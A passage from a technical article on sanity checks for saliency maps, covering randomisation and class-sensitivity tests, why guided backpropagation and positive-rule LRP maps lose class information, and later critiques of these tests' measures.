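The group suggests two reasons why so few people had noticed. Researchers have no known correct map to compare with, so they can easily blame the network when a map looks odd. Most images in the standard collections also show only one kind of object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object.

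### Why many layers can erase the class

Several of the methods fail for the same mathematical reason. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a class score among the units in the layer below according to how much each contributed, and repeats this down to the pixels. One popular version, the z⁺-rule, counts only positive contributions. If three units contribute 3, 1 and −2 to the unit above, they receive ¾, ¼ and none of that unit's share of the score. Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation backpropagation use the same rule.

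Each step of the z⁺-rule multiplies the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved what happens when such steps follow one another. Suppose A₁, A₂, A₃, … are non-negative matrices that approach a limit, and the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Then their product approaches a rank-1 matrix:

A₁ · A₂ · A₃ · … → c γᵀ,

where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying this matrix by any signal v gives c · (γᵀv), which is the vector c times a single number. The signal v can change the size or the sign of the result, but not its pattern. Since programs rescale maps for display, even the size disappears.

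This happens because the columns of the first matrix have no negative entries, so they lie within a cone. Every column of the product A₁ · A₂ is a sum of those columns with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the same cone. Under the theorem's conditions, the cone narrows with each further multiplication until only one direction is left.

A network with two units per layer shows how quickly this can happen. Let the backward signal for "cat" be (1, 0) and the signal for "dog" be (0, 1), and let each layer turn a signal (a, b) into (0.8a + 0.6b, 0.6a + 0.8b). For comparison, a second network has one negative weight and turns (a, b) into (0.8a − 0.6b, 0.6a + 0.8b). The table gives the cosine between the cat signal and the dog signal, where 1 means that the two maps are the same:

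| Layers crossed | All weights positive | One weight negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9992 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.99998 | 0 |

After three layers, the cat and dog signals are almost indistinguishable in the positive network, while in the other network they stay at right angles through any number of layers.

The theorem describes an infinite chain of matrices, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights, so Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with the same sizes as VGG-16's layers. After seven matrices, the remaining differences were too small for the computer to represent.

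Convolution slows the loss because each filter mixes signals only within a small patch. A later layer can still make one region of the map brighter than another, but it can't change the pattern inside a region. The group saw this in a version of LRP that applies a signed rule to the fully connected layers and a largely positive rule to the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomisation changed the local strength of the image structure in its maps, but not the underlying structure itself.

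#### Measuring the convergence

The group also devised a way to measure this loss in a real network, called cosine similarity convergence. The procedure is:

1. Run an image forward through the network.
2. Choose a layer and replace the backward signal there with a random vector.
3. Send it down to the pixels with the method's own rule, recording the signal at every layer.
4. Repeat with another random vector.
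5. Compute the cosine between the two signals at each layer.

The cosine between two random vectors with many entries is near zero. If it rises towards 1 as the method carries the vectors back down through the layers, the method is discarding what distinguished them. In convolutional layers, the group computed the cosine separately at each position in the image. It used five random vectors for each of the 200 images, which gave 1,000 paths of the cosine through the network.

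Sixt and colleagues report that the cosine reached at least 0.99 for every method they measured except DeepLIFT and LRP-z. LRP-z is a version of LRP that equals gradient × input in a network with only ReLUs, max-pooling and linear layers. Another version of LRP, which gives heavy weight to negative contributions, converged less strongly in VGG-16. The z⁺-rule gave a median cosine above 0.999999 even in a network with only six layers.

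DeepLIFT, which normally avoids the failure, also supports this explanation. It compares the network's activations for the photograph with those for a reference image, such as a blank or blurred one, and passes the differences back. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other, because a negative contribution through a negative weight becomes positive. When the group removed this interaction, each stream became a chain of matrices whose signs could no longer cancel, and DeepLIFT converged like the others. This is good evidence that the missing interaction between signs causes the failure, rather than some other feature the failing methods share.

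#### Why the theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation removes negative signals but keeps negative weights. In matrix form, one step is

r ← Wᵀ · max(0, M · r),

where r is the backward signal, M sets the signal to zero at units that were off, and Wᵀ holds the layer's weights. The matrix Wᵀ contains entries of both signs, so the theorem's main condition fails. The step also isn't a fixed matrix at all, because which values the max(0, …) removes depends on the signal. Two classes can lose different parts of their signals in the same layer.

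The convergence measure still works for guided backpropagation because it needs only the signals, not a matrix. The convergence was therefore measured for this method rather than derived from the theorem. Sixt and colleagues say that the method's ReLU causes "a different failure" and refer to the input-recovery proof by Nie and colleagues for the theory. The distinction matters for repairing the method, because letting negative signals through would restore the class information, but in guided backpropagation it would also restore the plain gradient and its noise.

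### Repeating the tests on images and text

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the apparent failure of integrated gradients comes from multiplying by the input. They ran cascading randomisation on an Inception network, computed integrated gradients with and without the multiplication, and repeated each step with ten sets of random weights.

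Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third layer of the cascade onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was almost half what it was with the multiplication. With the multiplication, the object remained visible. The Spearman correlation fell close to zero after the first step in both cases. In the group's label-shuffling test on MNIST, the digit's shape likewise survived only with the multiplication. The group advises users to make maps both ways to see how much comes from the input.

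Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared eight methods without multiplying by the input. DeepLIFT and all the methods that leave the gradient unmodified responded to randomisation. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test. Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite Sixt and colleagues on this failure and note that neither method multiplies by the input.

The result for text was different. In BERT, a language model trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, integrated gradients changed under randomisation with or without the multiplication. The median cosine between the original and new explanations was near zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the group summed the scores over that list, so positive and negative scores could cancel. Such a list also has no outline that a viewer could recognise. A method's result on photographs therefore may not hold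 for text.

Gupta and Arora (2019) helped existing methods pass both kinds of randomisation test with a technique called "competition for pixels". It computes a map for every class and removes pixels from the chosen class's map if they are less relevant to that class than to other classes. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of tasks confounds the tests' results.

### Routine use in recent papers

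Researchers who propose or apply a method for explaining networks now often include a randomisation test, and the failure of guided backpropagation is now a standard reference point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that score each input feature, calls the failure of guided backpropagation and the deconvnet the most-discussed finding of the 2018 tests.

Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, give a full layer-by-layer result for a network that identifies plant diseases from photographs of leaves. They tested Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, on 40 pictures of apple leaves. The table shows the Spearman correlation with the original map as they randomised the network from the output down:

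| Random layers | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.392 | 0.746 |
| And the last feature block | 0.365 | 0.808 |
| And the four blocks below | 0.291 | 0.321 |
| Whole network | 0.177 | 0.256 |

Grad-CAM's maps changed as soon as the randomisation began. SmoothGrad's hardly changed until the randomisation reached deeper blocks, which Saini and Manikandan call a partial failure. This made them more cautious about another finding, that the brightest point of the SmoothGrad map fell on diseased tissue in 61 to 64 per cent of the pictures, compared with 28 to 32 per cent for Grad-CAM and about 16 per cent by chance. Diseased spots also have strong colours and textures, so a method that responds mainly to the image would find them too.

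SmoothGrad uses the true gradient, so its partial failure also shows that insensitivity to later layers isn't limited to modified backpropagation methods. The maps in this experiment used absolute values, which hide any change of sign.

The choice of measure can decide the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested maps that a small image classifier produces as part of its own calculation. After full randomisation, the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals. That figure alone would look like a clear failure, but the ranking of the image patches had become negatively correlated with the original ranking, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The maps were smooth and had no negative values, and any two such maps have a high cosine similarity. Integrated gradients had a lower cosine similarity of 0.628.

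*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) ran the test because the maps from its new method, SEAMS, can look like the output of an edge detector, a concern that applies directly to guided backpropagation too. On 100 ImageNet images, maps from trained and fully random networks had an average correlation of 0.278. The regions they selected had an overlap of only 0.042, where 1 is complete overlap. The SEAMS maps therefore depended on the network, despite their resemblance to edges.

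Some recent tests also compare each map with the input. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth's weather and climate, randomised a model with five different seeds. It then compared the trained model's map with the random model's, and each map with the input. Comparing the random model's map with the input directly measures how much of the input the map reproduces, which comparing the two maps doesn't. Integrated gradients did fairly well here, both for a forecast of Hurricane Laura and across 50 randomly chosen targets, despite its poor reputation on photographs.

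Maps from other methods still keep much of their structure after randomisation. *Playing the Network Backward* found that one form of LRP retained a Spearman correlation of 0.341 in a fully random VGG-16, and that its own LRP-based method retained 0.454 in a vision transformer. The routes that the backward calculation took through the networks changed sharply as soon as the top layer was randomised, even where the maps remained similar. The calculation can therefore depend on the learned weights even when the picture made from it doesn't show this.

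Guided backpropagation can fail the randomisation test and still locate objects well. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) measured how well the maps of various methods fall on the labelled object, using VGG-16. Guided backpropagation scored 0.632, close to the 0.651 of the paper's best new method and well above the 0.425 of a random map. The two results are compatible because an object in a photograph often has more and stronger edges than its background.

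## Testing whether the picture depends on the chosen unit or class

A second check uses the same trained network and photograph but changes the unit or class to be explained, to see whether the picture changes. If the maps for "cat" and "dog" are the same, they can't show why the network preferred one label to the other. Similarly, if two filters give the same picture of the same patch, the picture can't show what distinguishes them. This check needs no random network, so it avoids the choices about initial weights, biases and normalisation values that complicate a random baseline.

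### Why a method can pass one test and fail the other

Suppose a program ignores the chosen class and produces a map of where the last convolutional layer is most active. Randomising the weights would change the map, because the activations depend on the weights. But the map would be the same for every class, so the program would pass the parameter randomisation test and fail this one.

*What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) repeated the weight test and found that the maps did depend on the weights, contrary to the original 2018 report. It also accepted that the maps don't distinguish between classes. This didn't matter because the paper was comparing an ordinary network with one trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image that cause a wrong answer). That comparison requires maps that depend on the weights, but not necessarily on the class.

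*READ* (2026), which explains the decisions of video classifiers, reports both tests. Randomising the weights substantially changed the maps of every method it evaluated, but the methods differed in how much their maps changed between the predicted class and the runner-up. Two controls, one that always marks the centre of the frame and one that uses a random map, had a correlation of 1.00 in both tests because they depend on neither the weights nor the class.

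The earlier example with eight filters shows that guided backpropagation can produce similar pictures for different units. The gradients of units A and B were exact opposites, with a cosine of −1, but their guided maps had a cosine of 0.71.

### Different neurons, one photograph

Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016) provides the closest evidence on hidden units. It compares the gradient, the deconvnet and DeSaliNet, which uses the guided rule at each ReLU.

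Once a researcher has found a photograph that excites a neuron, the backward pass receives two kinds of information:

- the choice of neuron, which determines where the signal starts
- a record of the forward pass, consisting of the ReLU masks (which ReLUs were on) and the pooling switches

The record also carries information about the neuron, but only indirectly, because it comes from an image selected to excite that neuron.

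To separate the two, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the record fixed and changed the starting signal. They used AlexNet and a photograph of a house, and started from two layers: the last pooling layer, pool5, and the layer of class scores, fc8. For each layer and method, they made three pictures:

1. one for the most active neuron
2. one for another neuron, chosen at random from those that gave a non-zero picture
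3. one for a random mixture of all the neurons, with no negative weights

The three pictures barely differed, and the differences were smallest in the deeper layer. The third picture's similarity to the others is the strongest evidence, because it doesn't represent any particular neuron. The paper concluded that these methods give "poor direct characterizations of neurons", especially deep ones. The published comparison uses a single photograph and was judged by eye, so it doesn't show how similar the pictures are on average.

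Pictures from pool5 and fc8 covered different amounts of the image because their units have receptive fields of different sizes, which the architecture determines. Values are strongest near the centre of the receptive field and faint at the sides. Rescaling a VGG-16 picture to brighten its faint values made the full receptive field visible. A version made with random filters and no record of the forward pass had a similar extent. A picture that seems to single out one part of the photograph may therefore show only the position and size of the unit's receptive field.

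#### What the masks and switches contribute

Mahendran and Vedaldi also made pictures with eight combinations of backward rules. They turned the ReLU masks on or off, did the same for the step that removes negative backward signals, and either used the pooling switches or put each value back at the centre of its pooling window. Together with the neuron experiment, this gives a rough division of labour:

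| Part of the backward pass | Main effect on the picture |
|---|---|
| Choice of neuron | The extent of the picture, but little of its content |
| Removal of negative signals | Recognisable edges |
| ReLU masks | Sharper edges and, with the switches, emphasis on the foreground object |
| Pooling switches | Slightly clearer detail |

The guided rule gave a recognisable picture even without switches, and this picture was arguably crisper than the deconvnet's with them.

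The switches nevertheless hold more information about the photograph than the masks do. The two researchers trained networks to reconstruct a photograph from another network's output, with or without these records. The error was 36 per cent lower with switches alone than with masks alone, and using both lowered it by a further 15 per cent. A record can therefore hold a lot of information about an image without making a guided picture much crisper.

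The masks store which units were on and the switches store where the responses were, but neither stores how strong the responses were. The two researchers compare this to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The phases set where the peaks of each wave fall, and the amplitudes set how strong each wave is. If someone keeps the phases and replaces the amplitudes with random values, the edges of the image are still recognisable. Similarly, a backward pass can redraw edges from the masks and switches even when its starting signal is random.

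The maps' emphasis on the foreground is useful for separating objects from their backgrounds. The pair tested this on 4,276 photographs, although only 215 of the 445 object categories were among the classes AlexNet had learned. The average overlap with the correct outline was 55.6 per cent for the guided rule, 48.3 per cent for the deconvnet and 46.3 per cent for a fixed blob in the middle of the image. The guided maps therefore contain information about objects, including those for which the network has no class, but the same map would appear whichever class the user selected.

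In the neuron experiment, the plain gradient barely changed either, but Nie and colleagues later found that it changed greatly with the class. They even cite Mahendran and Vedaldi among the earlier studies that observed this. The disagreement may come from how the maps were judged, since a noisy cloud of pixels can keep its overall shape while most of its values change. If the later measurements are right, the masks and switches can't be the whole cause of the failure, because the gradient uses them too, and the removal of negative signals must also matter.

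### Changing the class

Nie and colleagues first made maps of their tabby photograph for its highest-scoring class and for several classes chosen at random. The guided and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same. To test this on more images, they took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, chose two random classes for each, and measured the distance between the two maps. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. If both maps have length 1 as vectors, it equals

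√(2 − 2 cos θ),

where θ is the angle between them. Identical maps have a distance of 0 and maps at right angles have a distance of 1.41.

In the trained VGG-16, the average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. Of those two, guided backpropagation had the slightly smaller distance. The gradient also had by far the largest distance in a random VGG-16, which has learned nothing about any class. A map can therefore change with the class without containing learned information. The change may only show that different outputs have different random weights.

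In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) compared maps for the classes that VGG-16 ranked most and least likely, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one example, the most likely class was a corgi and the least likely was a black widow spider. The photograph contains no spider, so a map for that class should show little of interest. For guided backpropagation, the rank correlation between the two maps was close to 1.

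Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The structural similarity between the two was very close to 1 for the insensitive methods, including guided backpropagation, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The second range is a useful reference because maps from the same photograph can be quite similar even when they respond to the class.

| Study | Photographs | Classes compared | Result for guided backpropagation |
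|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 10,000 | Two random classes | Much smaller distance than for the gradient |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1,000 | Most and least likely | Correlation close to 1 |
| Sixt and colleagues | 200 | Correct and random | Structural similarity close to 1 |

The three groups used different measures and different pairs of classes, so their agreement is strong evidence that guided class maps hardly depend on the class.

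#### The panda and the busby

Nie and colleagues also changed the class the network predicted. They started with a photograph of a panda that VGG-16 recognised and changed its pixel values by tiny amounts, in the directions that increased the network's error. The network then classified the panda as a busby, a tall fur hat. A method that explains the decision should give a different map for the new class. The gradient map changed significantly, but the guided map stayed almost the same, as expected of a method that redraws the photograph.

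This experiment isolates the effect of the class less well than changing the class directly, because the attack also changes which ReLUs are on, and that alone could have changed the gradient. This makes the result for guided backpropagation stronger, since its map stayed almost the same even though both the class and some of the ReLU masks had changed. The guided map still shows a panda and doesn't explain why the network answered "busby".

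#### Several objects in one image

Insensitivity to the class is easier to measure in an image with several objects. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) used grids of four photographs, each from a different class. The score for a class is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the photograph of that class. If a method gives the same map for all four classes, the four scores add up to 1 and average 0.25. A uniform map also averages 0.25, so a method that outlines all four objects clearly but gives the same map for every class scores no better.

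A method can score low even when its map is correct. In one grid, two dogs of different breeds shared so many features that each influenced the score for the other, so a map that marked both could have been correct. Rao and colleagues therefore also built a version in which each class score has no connection to the other three photographs, so any marks on those photographs must be wrong.

### From classes to convolutional units

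The explanation that Nie and colleagues offer for the class results depends on fc1, the lowest fully connected layer of VGG-16, so it may not apply to the convolutional units beneath. They plotted the weights of two fc1 units and found nearly the same distribution for both. From this, they inferred that all fc1 units have nearly the same guided map, G. A class map is then

Σ max(0, vₘ) · Gₘ ≈ G · Σ max(0, vₘ),

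where Gₘ is the map of the m-th fc1 unit and vₘ is the signal that reaches it from the class score. The class affects only the sum on the right, which is a single number, and rescaling removes it.

In the measurements, the maps barely change with the chosen class, but this explanation of why is only plausible. Two units can have the same distribution of weights and still respond to different things, as units with weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2) do. The guided map of several units is also not exactly the sum of their separate maps.

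The backward signal from a convolutional unit never passes through the fully connected layers, so it may keep more of what is specific to the unit. Results from Rebuffi and colleagues are consistent with this. They stopped the backward pass at various layers of VGG-16 and made a map from the signal at each one. The maps for the most and least likely classes had a correlation close to 1 at every layer, which suggests that much of the class information disappears near the top of the network. But each map reduces all the channels at a position to one number, which can hide differences between channels.

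Mahendran and Vedaldi's pool5 result is a reason for caution, because the pictures barely changed with the neuron even though pool5 lies below the fully connected layers. Two first-layer filters, however, always give different pictures, because each picture is just the filter.

For the second layer of an untrained network, we can estimate the similarity from the assumptions of the input-recovery proof. Take two units at the same position with independent random weights. Both pictures contain the same copy of the patch. They also share some of their noise, because both add up the same first-layer filters with weights that are never negative. If r is the ratio of noise to signal, the expected cosine between the pictures is about

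(1 + r²/π) / (1 + r²).

The factor 1/π is the shared part of the noise. It equals the squared average of max(0, v) divided by the average of max(0, v)², or (c²/2π) / (c²/2). In the second layer of VGG-16, r was about 0.7 at the centre of the patch and 2 at the corners, so the cosine is about 0.78 at the centre and 0.45 at the corners. For the plain gradient, the cosine would be about zero.

| Where the backward pass starts | Effect of changing the unit or class | Basis |
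|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | A different picture | Follows from the rule |
| Second layer, untrained VGG-16 | A partly different picture | Estimate |
| Middle layers, trained network | Probably a smaller change with depth | Inference |
| Pool5, trained AlexNet | Barely any change | Judged by eye |
| Class score, trained VGG-16 | Hardly any change | Measured on many images |

Small receptive fields can also make different filters' pictures look alike without any fault in the method. A patch a few pixels wide may contain only a single edge, and any filter that responds to the patch will produce a picture of that edge. The filters may still respond most strongly to quite different patterns in other patches.

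### A protocol for units

Since the evidence for middle layers is mostly indirect, anyone with a picture of a particular filter should run the check on that filter. It takes one forward pass per patch and one short backward pass per picture:

1. Choose one of the filter's maximal-response patches and make the guided picture.
2. Keep the patch and the position, and make pictures for about twenty other filters in the same layer. Include some that respond strongly to the patch and some that don't respond at all.
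3. Add a picture for a random non-negative mixture of all the channels at that position.
4. Start every backward pass before the unit's own ReLU and keep the display settings fixed, as for a random baseline.
5. Measure the similarity between the original picture and each of the others, using signed values.
6. Make gradient maps for the same units and compare them in the same way.
7. Repeat with several of the filter's other top patches.

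The position has to stay the same because two units at different positions take input from different parts of the photograph, so their pictures would differ even if the filter had no effect on the method's output.

The filters that don't respond are the hardest comparison, like the black widow spider in the class test. If a filter that doesn't respond to a patch of a wheel gives the same picture as the supposed wheel detector, the picture doesn't explain why one responds and the other doesn't. A match with the random mixture would count just as strongly against the picture as an explanation.

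When two filters both respond strongly, a match between their guided pictures is harder to interpret, because the filters may really depend on the same pixels in the same way. If their gradient maps are also alike, the filters probably have similar sensitivities on this patch. If the gradient maps clearly differ, the guided rule has removed the difference between the filters.

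## What passing or failing a randomisation test proves

Adebayo and colleagues justify the parameter randomisation test by arguing that a network's weights encode what it learned during training, so a method has to depend on the weights to explain what the network learned or help debug it. In a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the map.

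Later critics accept this principle but question whether similar maps from a trained and a randomised network show that the method ignores the weights. Both maps might be correct, the randomised network might still do much of what it did before, or the similarity measure might be misleading.

### When both maps could be correct

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute failures of the randomisation test to the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains one digit on an empty background. A trained network uses the digit to choose a label, and an untrained one may also respond to it because there is nothing else in the picture. A correct map would then highlight the digit for both networks, so similar maps wouldn't show that the method is faulty. ImageNet may have the same problem, because its photographs often show a single object near the centre.

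In their terms, the task is a confounder, a common cause that distorts a comparison. A task here means a collection of images and labels, which determines both what the trained network learns and which images the maps show. To remove its influence, they compare the two networks separately for each task and average the differences:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x),

where S(x; M) is network M's map of image x, Mₜ is the network after training on task t, M′ is the untrained network, and the last factor is the probability of task t given the image. The difference may be zero for ordinary classification and large for another task that contains the same image. In that case, the method does respond to training.

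Yona and Greenfeld built three such tasks:

| Images | Label to predict | Guided map after training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, about half of them cut in half | Whether the digit is complete | Clearly different from the random network's map |
| MNIST digits with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added | The digit for one network, the addition for another | Highlights the digit in the first network and the shape in the second |
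| Pairs of small photographs, one from each of two groups of classes | The class of the photograph from the first group | Highlights only that photograph |

Both networks in the second task were 99 per cent accurate, and the same image produced different guided maps depending on what the network had learned to name. For the third task, Yona and Greenfeld further trained an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on the pairs until it was about 77 per cent accurate. One pair showed an espresso and a baboon. Before the extra training, the guided map covered both photographs, as did the map from a random network. Afterwards, it covered only the espresso. The gradient map passed these tests too, so Yona and Greenfeld do not consider the randomisation test a reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

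These results contradict the claim that guided maps never depend on the weights. Adebayo and colleagues have also withdrawn that claim because of the bug in their code. But the results don't show that a guided map explains a particular decision. A network that only has to name shapes can learn filters that no longer respond to digits, and the digit would then disappear from its maps whichever shape the user asked about. Yona and Greenfeld could have tested this by comparing maps for different classes in one network, or by randomising only the last layer. On ordinary photographs, changing the class or randomising the last layer leaves guided maps almost the same. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence also consists of example maps judged by eye.

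The confounding argument has a further limit. When a trained and an untrained network give the same map of a photograph, a viewer can't tell from the map that the trained network learned anything, even if the map is correct for both. Guided maps would differ on specially designed images, but that is little help to someone who works with ordinary single-object photographs.

#### Tasks with a known answer

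Other work has used images with a known target to measure what Yona and Greenfeld judged by eye. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* used scenes with several objects and a network that answers questions about them. When the network correctly answered a question about one object's colour, an average of 64 per cent of the guided map's total value fell on that object. In a separate calculation, all the objects together received 72 per cent. A method that redrew every object equally would put much less on the target, so these maps evidently depended on the question. The result may not apply to ordinary classifiers, which receive an image but no question directing them to one object.

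*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) had already trained two networks on the same images of objects pasted into scenes, one with object labels and the other with scene labels. It also checked that each network relied mainly on the intended part by removing the other part. Removing the scene raised the object network's accuracy from 91.1 to 93.1 per cent, and removing the object raised the scene network's from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent. Yona and Greenfeld inferred what their networks relied on from accuracy alone. That is weaker evidence for the photograph pairs, where the network was wrong almost a quarter of the time.

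The test result depends on the network as well as the task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* tested a smoothed version of guided backpropagation on several detectors and singled out one on which it failed the randomisation test. A failure is therefore a result for a particular method, network and set of images.

### What randomising from the top leaves intact

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomisation tests and occlusion tests rank methods differently. An occlusion test leaves the network unchanged and covers parts of the image. A good map should give its highest values to the parts that lower the network's confidence the most when covered.

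The group made maps of 1,000 ImageNet photographs for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. It then replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP found the influential regions much better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients did. In the randomisation test, guided backpropagation had done worse than those three methods.

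Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no layer above can respond to it either, whatever its weights, so that pixel should be blank in the map before and after randomisation. The group kept the trained weights of a VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomised the rest with five different seeds. In LRP maps, the surface of a lake and an area of grass stayed unimportant, while the outline of a fish and a flagstick stayed important.

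#### Large activations stay influential

The group also proved that large activations tend to dominate a random layer. Suppose that a unit in this layer receives n_L large activations and n_S small ones, and that every large one is at least K times as big as every small one. The weights are random, with a normal distribution centred on zero. If the large activations make a positive total contribution, the chance that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

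½ − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(n_L/n_S)).

With K = 10 and equal numbers of large and small activations, this is 3.2 per cent. With nine times as many small activations as large ones, it is 9.3 per cent. The parts of the image that produce large activations in the last trained layer are therefore likely to stay influential after randomisation.

Skip connections preserve even more. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, and the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores because the skip connection carried most of the signal past the random layer. A map that hardly changes here may be right, since the network's output has not changed much either.

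This defence is weaker when the last layer is random. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tracked the accuracy of a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18 during cascading randomisation. Accuracy fell to about 0.1 per cent, the level of guessing, after the first step, which randomises the last layer. A faithful map could still show the same regions after that step, but it should no longer show the same reasons for choosing a class.

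#### Does the argument cover guided backpropagation?

Binder and colleagues assume that an input with a larger contribution receives a larger value in the map when they argue that large activations lead to similar maps. They prove this assumption for gradient × input, Shapley values (which divide a score by averaging over all combinations of inputs), and one form of LRP. Their proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, whose rule depends on whether a unit was on but not on how large its activation was. Two units with activations of 0.1 and 10 pass down the same signal if they receive the same one from above.

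Zheng and colleagues tested the role of large activations in a trained VGG-16. They started the backward pass from either the largest 10 per cent of a layer's activations or the smallest 10 per cent of its positive ones, and measured how well each map aligned with the photograph. The two maps clearly differed when the backward pass started in a low layer. The difference shrank with depth and disappeared in the higher layers for guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z⁺-rule.

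Zheng and colleagues conclude that large activations don't explain why these maps survive randomisation. The experiment supports this for the layer where the backward pass starts, but it doesn't rule out an influence from large activations in lower layers, which were present in both cases.

Guided class maps also stay almost the same when the user changes the class but not the weights. Preserved activations don't justify this, because correct maps for two classes should differ whenever the class scores depend on different pixels.

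The conflict with the occlusion test doesn't settle the matter either. Zheng and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation does well on that test because its high values mark pixels that feed many active units, so covering them disrupts almost any decision. In a photograph of one object, a map that outlines the object can find influential pixels without explaining the choice of class. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is an imperfect standard, because it produces partly implausible images. *qZACH-ViT* cautiously interprets two methods' strong results in tests that alter the image, because each method's maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity near 1.

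#### Removing weights instead of replacing them

In the weight-removal experiment of Zheng and colleagues, guided maps lost much of the content that had survived random replacement. The comparison is uneven, since removing most of the weights leaves few routes for any signal to return to the pixels. But it exposes a gap in the original inference, because it shows that a method can fail under random replacement and still depend on the weights. A fail means that the method ignores much of what distinguishes the learned weights from random ones, which is still a serious fault for someone who wants to know what a network has learned.

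If we replace a hidden unit's own filter and keep all the layers below, the new picture should still be blank wherever the lower layers don't respond. The pattern in the rest of the picture should change, so a comparison that includes large blank areas will make the method look less sensitive than it is.

### How the measure can decide the result

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of the later tests in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They reported that random and trained networks gave similar maps, both by eye and by measurement. In a short reply, *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed this result for integrated gradients to an analysis that ignored the signs of the maps' values and included pixels that receive a value of zero from any network.

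Integrated gradients with a black reference image gives zero to every black pixel. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image is black, so two maps of the same digit share most of their zeros. If two maps share zeros in a fraction k of their pixels and have unrelated positive values elsewhere, their expected Spearman correlation is about

ρ = 3k / (3k + (1 − k)²).

This measure gives 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80 per cent are, so two maps that share only a black background can score as almost identical.

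Sundararajan and Taly averaged the correlation over 50 MNIST images as they randomised a small network from the top:

| Values compared | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute values, pixels that are not black | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | Falls to 0 |

The middle figure reflects the multiplication by the input, because the two researchers got almost the same correlation, 0.424, when they multiplied images by random gradients. They also criticise rescaling, which hides the size of the values. The values of integrated gradients add up to the difference between the network's scores for the image and for the reference, and this total approached zero as the network became random. Adebayo and colleagues say their later paper addresses these concerns.

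The reply covers only integrated gradients on MNIST, and its authors say it doesn't show that any method is trustworthy. Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, but its maps can also share zeros. If black pixels have the value zero and the first layer has no biases, no first-layer filter fires on a completely black patch. The guided map is then zero in black areas for any network, trained or not, so a rank correlation should leave those areas out.

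#### Noise can look like sensitivity

Binder and colleagues found an opposite bias, which favours noisy maps. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, which measures how far their values rise and fall together. The group proved that, for maps with given average values and no negative covariance, the absolute value of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero, as it is for unrelated noise. Rank correlation and mean squared difference also favour noisy maps.

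As an extreme example, a program could use a network's weights only to seed a random number generator and display the resulting noise. Any change to the weights would produce an unrelated map, so the program would get an almost perfect score in a randomisation test without explaining anything.

Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks have some of the statistical properties of noise, which may partly explain their good scores. Binder and colleagues therefore reject using similarity scores to rank the methods that pass, and would use the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect. Their objection makes the gradient's pass less impressive, but the guided map is still insensitive to the last layer.

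Different measures can also disagree about the same maps. Zimmermann and Loho randomised the last three fully connected layers of a VGG-16 and compared maps from one of their own methods, SplitLRP. The HOG correlation was about 0.99 and the Spearman correlation about 1.00, which would suggest that nothing had changed, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56.

Some of this disagreement can come from rescaling, which affects SSIM but not rank correlation. Dividing the map (1, 1, 1, 10) by its maximum makes the first three values 0.1, whereas they would be 1 without the extreme pixel. Binder and colleagues instead divide by the square root of the average squared value, which makes those three values about 0.2. This reduces the extreme pixel's effect on the rest of the comparison, but it is less suitable for displaying a map because the values no longer have a fixed range.

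### Revised versions of the test

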